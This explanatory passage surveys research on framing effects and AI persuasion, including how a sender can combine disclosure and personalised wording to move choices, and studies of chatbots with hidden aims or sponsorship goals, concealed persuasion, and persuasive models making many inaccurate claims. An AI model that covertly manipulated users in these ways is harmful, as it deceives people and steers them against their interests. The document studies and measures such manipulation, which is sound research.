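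A standard Bayesian user can't show a framing effect, because "90% survive" and "10% die" mean the same thing to her. She may still respond to a speaker's choice of words if she can learn something from it. Suppose doctors who favor an operation say "90% survive" three-quarters of the time, and doctors who oppose it say so a quarter of the time. A patient who thought her doctor equally likely to favor or oppose the operation should, after hearing "90% survive", put the probability that he favors it at 75%. If she then agrees to the operation because of his implied recommendation, she is responding to information rather than to pure framing.

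### The disease problem

The best-known test is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students read that a disease was expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programs. One group of 152 students read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group of 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first program, while under the second there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program, although the outcomes were the same in both versions.

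Later studies have usually found a smaller effect. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that when 36 teams repeated the experiment for a 2014 project, the effect was 53% to 67% of its original size. In autumn 2020, he ran his own version, asking 1,000 Americans how to relax Covid restrictions. The gap between the two wordings was about 5 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. This result was unusual, since most of the 11 other estimates from 2020 that Gaines collected were at least as large as the 36-team result, though none matched the original.

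Critics have asked whether the two versions state the same facts. The psychologist David Mandel argued that the effect is a linguistic artifact because people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The first program would then be better in the "saved" version than in the "die" version. Joe and Leif (2013) report in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the effect persisted with more precise wording.

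The versions also omit different information, because one mentions only the people saved by the sure program and the other only the deaths. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) attributes part of the effect to such mismatches. DeKay repeated the experiment in 2026 with 1,697 people and still found a framing effect among the 477 who chose between completely described options, so incomplete descriptions explain only some of the effect.

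### Gains and losses from a reference point

Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each additional unit matters less than the one before, for gains and losses alike, and a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. (The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which the calculations below leave out.)

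"200 saved" invites people to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while "400 die" invites them to start from no deaths and count losses. Suppose the value of a gain is the square root of the number of lives, and the value of a loss is minus the square root:

| Reference point | Sure program | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 deaths | √200 = 14.1 | 1/3 × √600 = 8.2 | Sure program |
| No deaths | −√400 = −20 | 2/3 × −√600 = −16.3 | Gamble |

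The extra weight on losses doesn't affect which program the user prefers here. Doubling it would double both figures in the second row, and without the square roots the two programs would tie in both rows, whatever the weight. The weight does matter when a choice trades a gain against a loss.

For example, an app asks a subscriber to choose between a plan with extras and a plan without them. The extras cost 6 euros a month and are worth 5 euros to her, so a Bayesian would decline them. This subscriber gives losses 1.5 times the weight of gains.

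- "Add the extras for 6 euros a month" makes the basic plan her reference point. Adding them is worth 5 − 1.5 × 6 = −4, so she declines.
- "Drop the extras and save 6 euros a month" makes the fuller plan her reference point. Dropping them is worth 6 − 1.5 × 5 = −1.5, so she keeps them.

Both wordings offer the user the same two plans at the same prices, and she has to click one of them. The wording would change her choice if the extras were worth between 4 and 9 euros to her.

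Whether the second wording harms her depends on which of her conflicting choices the experimenter treats as her real preference. If a euro paid and a euro's worth of extras count equally, she loses 1 euro a month. In the disease problem, neither program is the correct choice. Gaines calls risk aversion "a taste, not an error", and the only inconsistency is that the taste changes with the wording.

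Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this difficulty. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once: first between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, then between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% took the risky gain and the sure loss, although that combination is better whatever happens, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When 86 other people saw the combined odds and amounts, all of them chose the better combination. A system that presented the decisions separately could therefore leave people worse off by anyone's standard.

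### A second lever for the sender

A sender can choose both what information such a user gets and how to word her choice. In the shopping app from the section on the prosecutor, 30 of every 100 products suit the buyer. Suppose a product costs 1 and is worth 2 if it suits her and nothing if it doesn't, so she gains or loses 1 as before. Let p be her probability that the product suits her, and suppose losses again count 1.5 times as much as gains.

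If the app says "Buy this for 1", she expects to gain 2p and counts the price as a loss of 1.5, so she buys when p is at least 3/4. If the app puts the product in her basket and says "Keep it, or remove it and save 1", she counts removing it as a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.5 × 2p, so she keeps it when p is at least 1/3.

The most the app can sell is still the prior divided by the threshold:

| Buyer and wording | Probability needed to buy | Most sales per 100 products | Buyer's gain, in worth minus price |
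|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, either wording | 50% | 60 | 0 |
| Loss-averse, "Buy this" | 75% | 40 | 20 |
| Loss-averse, "Keep it or remove it" | 33% | 90 | −30 |

Bayes plausibility holds in every row, because the buyer's posteriors still average 30%. It limits what information can achieve at a given threshold, but not how far wording can move the threshold. A researcher who compared the app's 90 sales with the Bayesian ceiling of 60 might wrongly conclude that the buyer misread the recommendations. The first wording protects her, because the app has to recommend better products to sell anything.

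*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models the second lever differently. A frame changes the user's prior but not her payoffs, and she then updates by Bayes' rule on whatever the sender discloses. Suppose the prosecutor's choice of language raises the judge's prior from 30% to 40%, while 30 of 100 defendants are still guilty. He can now flag two-thirds of the innocent instead of three-sevenths, and gets about 77 convictions instead of 60. The judge sees nothing wrong, because under her beliefs her posteriors average 40%, which matches her prior. But only about 53 of her 100 decisions are correct.

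A much smaller shift can matter if the disclosure rule is fixed. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, the investigation flags every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (They state these rates the other way round, but their figures fit only this version.) A judge with a prior of 33% is just under 50% sure of guilt after a flag, so she never convicts. With a prior of 33.3%, she convicts about 66% of defendants. They prove that such jumps are typical for a large class of fixed disclosure rules, whereas the sender's best achievable payoff changes only gradually if the sender can adjust the rule to the frame. An experimenter who varies the wording but keeps the information fixed could therefore get very different results from nearly identical simulated users.

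### A different frame for each user

A system that talks to users separately can also choose the wording that works on each one. Tversky and Kahneman note that their value function doesn't describe everyone. Suppose half of the app's buyers give losses 1.5 times the weight of gains, and the other half give gains 1.5 times the weight of losses. The second group's thresholds are the mirror image of the first group's: their threshold for buying is 1/3 when the app says "Buy this" and 3/4 when it says "Keep it or remove it".

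If everyone gets the same wording and the same disclosure rule, the app does best by recommending 90 of every 100 products, which leaves buyers believing there is a 1/3 chance that a recommended product suits them. Only one group buys at those odds, so average sales are 45. If the app instead gives each buyer the wording that persuades her group, both groups buy and average sales are 90. The app can learn which group a buyer belongs to by recommending a single product with either wording and seeing whether she buys it.

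A researcher who assigned the two wordings at random would miss this and find no framing effect, because each wording sells 45 products on average when shown to every buyer. To test a personalized system, the researcher has to compare it with the best single wording, using the same information.

### Experiments with AI assistants

Experiments on AI assistants rarely isolate wording in this way, but they show how much a conversation can change a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored".

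| Set-up | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Position alone made little difference, but what the chatbot said made a large difference. The labels didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

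The sponsored books were chosen at random, so sponsorship was no evidence that a book would suit the reader. But a persuasive chatbot can choose which facts to mention and how to word them, and even an informed Bayesian might respond to a true detail about a book. The gap of 34 points between the second and third rows therefore measures the combined effect of the chatbot's choice of facts and its wording. The harm is also uncertain. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of their book, 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between set-ups. After participants learned which books had been sponsored, this share fell by about 5 points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

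*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) measured harm more directly, in a randomized trial with 233 people. In financial decisions, 35.8% of participants shifted toward harmful options with a neutral assistant, and 62.3% did with one that had a hidden aim. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were 12.8% and 42.3%. Giving the manipulative assistant established psychological tactics didn't increase its effect.

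*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a much larger study from Google DeepMind, found a similar gap between the use of manipulative tactics and their results. In the study, 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some first talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them toward one option, while others read cards that favored one option. In the investment task, 62% of people staked bonus money on their chosen strategy after talking to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, compared with 60% after talking to a model given only the covert goal and 52% after reading cards. In the health task, 11% gave up bonus money for a trial of a supplement after talking to the model instructed to use manipulative tactics and 10% after reading cards, which isn't a significant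 difference.

In the policy conversations, the model with explicit instructions used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other model. The two models' effects on people didn't differ significantly, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. A simulated user who responded more strongly to every added tactic would not resemble these participants.

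Wording can also influence a person through the assistant's advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave language models high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as a gain, as a loss or neutrally. The category of advice changed in 32% of 6,644 sets of questions. In the most common change, the advice was uncertain under gain wording and "no" under loss wording. Rewriting the probabilities in a standard form cut such changes from 34% to 7% in a matched comparison. A user whose own choices don't depend on framing could still get different advice depending on how she phrases her question.

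### Do framing effects shrink when it matters?

A skeptic can argue that framing effects are limited to short hypothetical questions, and that the wording wouldn't sway people with experience or something at stake. The original disease experiment did find a much larger effect than is typical. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) lists an average standardized effect of 0.31 from a 1998 review of 136 studies, compared with about 1 for the original experiment. An effect of 0.31 amounts to about 15 percentage points when choices are near an even split. The true average may be lower, because journals tend to publish larger effects. But publication bias can't account for the results of the 36-team project, because its teams reported whatever they found.

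The evidence on stakes and experience is mixed. Gaines expected the pandemic to make people choose more carefully, and his small overall effect fits that. But participants who knew someone who had died of Covid showed a gap of about 20 points, larger than that of the other participants. This group was too small for a firm conclusion. Tversky and Kahneman found the reversal among physicians and university faculty as well as students, and people in their two-choice experiment behaved similarly when they played for real money.

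More information may make people's choices depend less on wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), 198 students could open cards with details about each option before choosing. Those who opened at most one card showed a 19-point gap between gain and loss wording, while those who opened more showed no clear gap. The cards may not be the cause, because the students decided how many to open, and the gain questions always came first and covered different topics from the loss questions.

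### Manipulation by construction

If framing effects on people vary this much, an experimenter who builds a large one into a simulated user can decide the outcome in advance. In the shopping example, let w be the weight on losses relative to gains:

most sales with "Keep it or remove it" = 60% × w, up to 100%

most sales with "Buy this" = 60% ÷ w

With w = 1.5, a system trained on sales will learn to use the first wording and can sell up to 90 products out of 100, compared with at most 66 when w = 1.1. The experiment can show whether the training method finds and exploits the weakness, but the programmer's choice of w determines the size of the effect.

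The problem remains when a language model plays the user. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested how simulated respondents reacted to news-style messages on topics such as crime and health care. The messages had shifted people's responses by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. When each simulated respondent was described only by demographic traits, the shift was 0.64 with one model and 0.45 with another. The paper's own method reduced the overreaction, but the effects were still several times too large. Chandramouli and Gernand found gaps of 27 to 79 points between gain and loss wording in six models that chose without seeing any cards.

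The error can go in either direction. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a model nearly always took the sure option under both wordings when the prompt didn't name the framing effect. When the prompt named it, the model took the sure option 99% of the time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. The same model could therefore make an AI system look harmless or highly manipulative, depending on the prompt. This is a particular problem for Dütting and colleagues' approach, which uses language models to predict how a frame will change a user's beliefs.

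*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes proposals to use such simulations mainly for relative comparisons, such as which of several messages works best, because the simulations tend to exaggerate real effects. A developer who had a correct ranking still wouldn't know whether the best frame changes one choice in a hundred or one in three.

An experimenter can show the effect of this assumption by training the system against simulated users with different values of w. At w = 1 the wording has no direct effect on the user's choice, so if it still affects sales, either it carries information or the program contains an error. Raising w in steps then shows how strong the weakness has to be before the system learns to exploit it. The experimenter can compare that value with the gap that the same two wordings produce in people making the same purchase.

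## Simulated persuasion targets compared with people

Comparing a simulated user with people requires knowing how people's beliefs change during a conversation. Most persuasion studies measure beliefs only before and after, so they can't distinguish someone who moves 20 points toward a chatbot's position at the first argument from someone who moves the same distance a little with each message. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people what they believed after every message and tested three simulated users against the results. They call their framework PersuasionTrace and the person or program being persuaded the target.

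### Ratings after every message

Moore and colleagues collected 255 conversations, each with a different participant in the United States. In the standard version, participants rated their agreement with a statement, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-5, whose instructions allowed it to lie, then argued for the statement if the rating was 50 or lower, and against it if the rating was higher. It sent four messages of at most 300 characters, and participants gave a new rating after each one.

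In 106 of the conversations, participants instead discussed a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job, and in 24 they spoke aloud. In all three versions, participants moved toward GPT-5's side significantly more than a control group of only nine people who had talked about something unrelated.

Another 84 participants discussed the statement about social media, and Moore and colleagues used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters by how their ratings changed over time. The 44 people in one cluster barely moved, ending 4 points closer to GPT-5's position on average. The 40 people in the other moved a long way early on, then drifted partway back, ending 44 points closer on average.

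The algorithm returned two clusters because the researchers set it to look for two, so the result doesn't show that there are two kinds of people. Moore and colleagues say that the clusters mostly reflect how far people moved. Even so, as in Enke's experiment, people differed greatly, which the average of about 23 points doesn't show.

By Bayes plausibility, a Bayesian who correctly allowed for GPT-5's strategy shouldn't expect their belief to drift back. But noise in the ratings could also produce this drift, because someone who accidentally overshoots on one rating will usually give a less extreme one next time.

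### A network of linked beliefs

Moore and colleagues' simulated target stores its beliefs as a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram used in the section on feeds to explain polarization. For the statement about social media, the network contains four related beliefs, including that feeds shorten people's attention spans and that digital literacy programs limit the damage. One language model wrote these beliefs and drew the arrows between them. A second set the strength of the arrows by estimating how likely a random American adult would be to hold each combination of beliefs, so the network starts from a language model's estimate of public opinion.

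The target handles each message in three steps.

1. A language model splits the message into at most five claims. For each claim, it records which beliefs the claim concerns, whether the claim helps the persuader's goal, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
2. A formula updates the network for each claim.
3. A language model reads the updated beliefs and writes the target's reply.

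Each target responds to only one of the three styles. The formula uses the claim's support for the persuader's goal (s, from 0 to 1), its relevance to a belief (r, from 0 to 1) and its force for this particular target (φ):

f = (φ ÷ 3) × r

u = 2 × (s − 0.5)

ratio = 1 + f × u if u is positive, or 1 ÷ (1 + f × |u|) if u is negative

The network multiplies the odds on the belief by this ratio and rescales its probabilities to add up to 1. Moore and colleagues don't state how they calculate φ. The division by 3 suggests that it is the sum of the claim's three style scores, each multiplied by the target's susceptibility to that style. The following example assumes this.

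Suppose a target is 50% sure that feeds shorten attention spans, and GPT-5 says that large studies show this. This claim scores 0.9 for both support and relevance, 0.85 for logic and 0.25 for emotion. If the target responds only to logic, f is 0.255 and u is 0.8, so the ratio is 1.2 and the belief rises to 55%. If it responds only to emotion, the ratio is 1.06 and the belief rises to 51%.

The change then passes along the arrows. If the first target gives the statement about social media a 66% chance of being true when feeds shorten attention spans, and 34% when they don't, its agreement with the statement rises from 50% to 51.5%.

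### How far the update is Bayesian

The network follows the mechanics of Bayesian updating. It stores a probability for every combination of beliefs, multiplies by a ratio, and carries the change through to linked beliefs consistently. But the ratio comes from how strongly the message appeals to this target, so it isn't a likelihood ratio.

Treating susceptibility as a form of trust is plausible for a single message but harder to defend over a whole conversation. Someone who has found that experts are usually right should move further when an expert speaks, so the ratio might represent the target's own estimate of the likelihoods. But as in the sycophancy calculation, if a Bayesian correctly allows for how the sender chooses messages, the ratios in favor of a false claim must average 1, so some messages would have to lower her belief. GPT-5 argues for the same side throughout, so nearly all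 its claims get a ratio above 1. The network has no variable for the fact that GPT-5 would have argued for that side anyway, so at best it resembles a naive Bayesian. The formula also gives a repeated argument the same weight as a new one, which is correlation neglect.

In the 32 standard conversations, people moved less when GPT-5 did more to build its own credibility, and the same pattern appeared in 750 conversations from an earlier dataset, DebateGPT. The formula cannot reproduce this pattern because susceptibility in the network ranges from 0 to 1, so an appeal to authority can fail to move a simulated target but cannot backfire. These are correlations, though, and GPT-5 may have appealed to its credentials when a participant was already resisting.

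### Comparison with prompted language models

Researchers usually simulate a target by prompting a language model to play one. Moore and colleagues compared their network with two such targets. Both received the statement and a starting belief, and one also received the related beliefs, but no formula for updating them. The last three columns are in points on the 100-point belief scale.

| Target | Human-likeness score | Replay error | Extra movement under bare restatement | Gap between arguing for and against |
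|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief network | 81.3 | 14.29 | −6.9 | 7.7 |
| Prompted model | 64.7 | 14.54 | +7.6 | 15.4 |
| Prompted model with related beliefs | 64.2 | 14.50 | +9.8 | 23.6 |
| People | 80.0 | 15.07 | Not tested | Not tested |

The main evidence for the network is its human-likeness score, which comes from another language model, GPT-5.4. It read each conversation with its belief ratings and judged how human the target seemed, and the network scored about as high as real people. But the judge also saw the target's replies. The network's prompt included instructions to write short, natural replies that push back on unwelcome styles of argument, while the other targets' prompts gave no such guidance. Part of the 17-point gap may therefore come from the writing rather than the beliefs. The size of the human sample is also unclear, because Moore and colleagues report judging 50 conversations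 from a group they list as having 32.

Replay error is a more direct test of beliefs. The researchers started each simulated target from the beliefs of one of the 84 people who discussed social media, then compared its final beliefs with those of a person who had started with similar ones. The three simulated targets' errors differ by at most a quarter of a point, which Moore and colleagues call a pilot signal. All three had a smaller error than one person had in predicting another, but this doesn't show that they behave more like people than other people do. If half of people moved 4 points and half moved 44, roughly as in the two clusters, predicting one person from another chosen at random would be exactly right half of the time and 40 points off the other half, for an average error of 20. A simulated user that always moved 24 points would have the same average error, even though no person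 moved that amount.

The third measure uses a "naive" persuader, which only says in every message that the statement is true or that it is false. The network moved less in response to this persuader than to GPT-5's arguments, while both prompted targets moved more. In one conversation about government censorship of the internet, a prompted target moved less than 1 point in response to GPT-5's arguments and 89 points in response to the naive persuader.

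That is a serious fault in the prompted targets, but the network did better largely because of its design. Its formula gives a bare assertion little force because the assertion contains little logic, emotion or authority. We also don't know how far the naive persuader would have moved people, because nobody tested it on them. It might have moved them somewhat, since familiar statements tend to seem truer.

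The last measure compares how far a target moves when the persuader argues for a statement with how far it moves when the persuader argues against it. For example, when the statement was that felons should regain the right to vote, one prompted target went from 1% to 93% agreement when the persuader argued for it, but stayed at 99% when the persuader argued against it. Moore and colleagues treat a smaller gap as better, which is reasonable for detecting a language model's political leanings. But people may also be easier to move in one direction than the other.

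### Six persuaders and three rankings

These differences affect which AI system looks most persuasive. Moore and colleagues ran five current language models and the naive persuader against each simulated target, with 405 conversations per pairing. The naive persuader ranked second of six against the ordinary prompted target, first against the one with related beliefs, and last against the network. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much worse against the network than against the prompted targets.

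The six persuaders never talked to people in this test, so we can't tell which target ranks the five language models correctly. But it seems unlikely that repeating a statement four times would persuade people better than all five models. A system that learned to repeat itself because repetition persuaded a simulated target might look harmless when tested on people, and the developer would learn little from that test about what the system would have learned from real users.

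### From a predicted response to a real one

A stronger test is to optimize a persuader against a simulated user and then try it on people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), as part of three experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 people in the United Kingdom, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model and rated their agreement again.

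The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train another model to predict how far a reply would move a participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The prediction model is a simple simulated user that responds to each message but keeps no separate record of its beliefs.

With open-source persuaders, choosing replies in this way added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 on new participants, but it reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With developers' finished models, such as GPT-4.5, it added about 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8. Training on a simulated user can therefore carry over to people, at least when the simulation learned from many human conversations.

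### Facts against rhetorical techniques

The same experiments compared eight persuasion strategies by randomly assigning each conversation a prompt. The basic prompt contained only an instruction for the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others contained instructions to tell stories, to show that similar people agreed, or to tie the position to the participant's moral values. The most effective prompt, an instruction to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appealing to moral values did worse than the basic prompt, as did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views.

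Tailoring the conversation to the participant added only about 0.4 points, whereas using the right wording for each buyer doubled sales in the previous section's shopping example. The difference could be because people vary less than those invented buyers, or because the models weren't good at tailoring.

The successful prompts and models produced conversations with high information density, meaning many fact-checkable claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The estimated correlation was 0.77, though the data are compatible with values from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers randomized the prompts but not the number of claims, so a prompt could also have worked through something else it changed, such as reply length.

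Moore and colleagues found no clear link between logical argument and persuasion, but this isn't strong evidence against the role of information. GPT-5's messages were limited to 300 characters, and the study's logic score measures how prominent reasoning is in a message, not how many facts it contains. The 2025 experiments also assigned strategies at random, which makes their comparisons of techniques more reliable.

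The more persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to provide facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 9.4 points and 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

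False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. In one condition, a model told to use fabricated information was not significantly more persuasive. But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison is weak evidence of how persuasive a more dishonest model could be.

### Expert persuaders at two speeds

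If people respond to the number of claims, AI systems have an advantage over human persuaders, who type more slowly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with leading models and several groups of people, who competed for cash prizes. One group was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues themselves.

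| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching had debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterward, they made 54% more claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

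The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers made it write about as much as a debater and take about as long, its claims fell from 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This supports the role of information density, but the restriction also changed the length and speed of the replies. Participants who receive 300 words at once may have less chance to think of objections than those who receive 50 words after a minute and a half.

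When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to an AI also gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional canvasser. Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

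### When the claims are false

Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor judges of accuracy. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were false. Their sense of having learned something was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

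Requiring accuracy can still limit a persuader. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories. The models could talk people both into and out of these beliefs, though arguments against a theory produced more of the large changes. But prompting a model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs.

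If the supply of true claims differs between topics, this result can be reconciled with the finding that true and false claims persuade equally well. Each side of a political question usually has plenty of facts in its favor, so a persuader who gives up false claims can replace them with true ones. A false conspiracy theory has far fewer. The factual bot in the sycophancy simulations was limited in the same way.

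### Trusting the claims or counting them

Two very different users could produce these results. One is a naive Bayesian whose only mistake, like that of the naive users in the number-rule task, is to believe that the claims are true and fairly chosen. Suppose she starts out 50% sure of the persuader's position and thinks that each claim multiplies the odds by 1.05. She is 64% sure after 12 claims and 86% sure after 37. False claims move her as far as true ones, because she can't tell them apart.

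The other user hardly considers the content of the claims and takes a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This might be a sensible shortcut with human speakers, if people with a weak case tend to run out of things to say. But a language model can produce dozens of claims for any position, so the number of claims is almost no evidence of a strong case. An informed Bayesian would therefore ignore the number, and would also discount claims she couldn't check.

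Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between explanations of this kind with their data. They add a third possibility, that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing.

The way the effect grows with the number of claims doesn't settle the question. Going from 12 claims to 37 raised the AI's effect from about 10 points to 14, while the naive Bayesian's shift in the example would rise from 14 points to 36. The comparison is loose, because agreement with a policy isn't a probability. But the Bayesian's shift would grow less if she treated later claims as overlapping with earlier ones, and the other user might also be less impressed by each further argument.

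The follow-up slightly favors explanations in which people took in the content. Psychologists have found that opinions tend to fade faster when people form them without much thought. The AI's effect didn't fade faster than that of human persuaders, as it might have if people had merely been impressed by the volume of its arguments, but the remaining effects were too small to support a firm conclusion.

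### An experiment to separate them

An experimenter has to vary the number of claims separately from their content, and control what participants believe about the writer, to distinguish the two users. The question should have a definite answer, unlike most political questions, and the texts should all be the same length. A separate group could first read the claims one at a time, which would show how much each claim changes people's beliefs on its own and which claims are irrelevant to the question.

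| What participants read | Naive Bayesian | Person impressed by quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 relevant claims | Moderate shift | Moderate shift |
| The same 12 claims and 25 facts with no bearing on the question | Moderate shift | Large shift |
| 37 relevant claims | Large shift | Large shift |
| The same 37 claims, from a writer known to have ignored whether they were true | No shift | Large shift |

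In the last row, participants would have to pass a quiz on how the writer worked. As in the test proposed for the number-rule task, a naive Bayesian who accepts this information no longer has any misplaced trust, so the claims stop changing her beliefs.

Some people might shift in the last row but not in the second, where the facts are irrelevant. The content would be moving them even though they knew it was worthless, so they would be neither overtrusting Bayesians nor impressed by quantity. The third explanation, a single convincing argument, predicts the same results in this table as the naive Bayesian. To test it, the experimenter would compare the effect of the full list with the effect of each claim alone. If one argument accounts for the whole effect, the list should move each person about as far as its strongest claim would alone.

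An experimenter could run the same four conditions on a simulated target. The irrelevant facts would probably not affect Moore and colleagues' network, because its formula multiplies by relevance. But the network's beliefs would still shift in the last row's condition, since the formula doesn't depend on whether the writer cares about the truth. The experimenter would also have to spread the claims over several messages, because the network counts at most five claims in each. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments averaged nearly six, so this limit could hide part of the AI's advantage over people.
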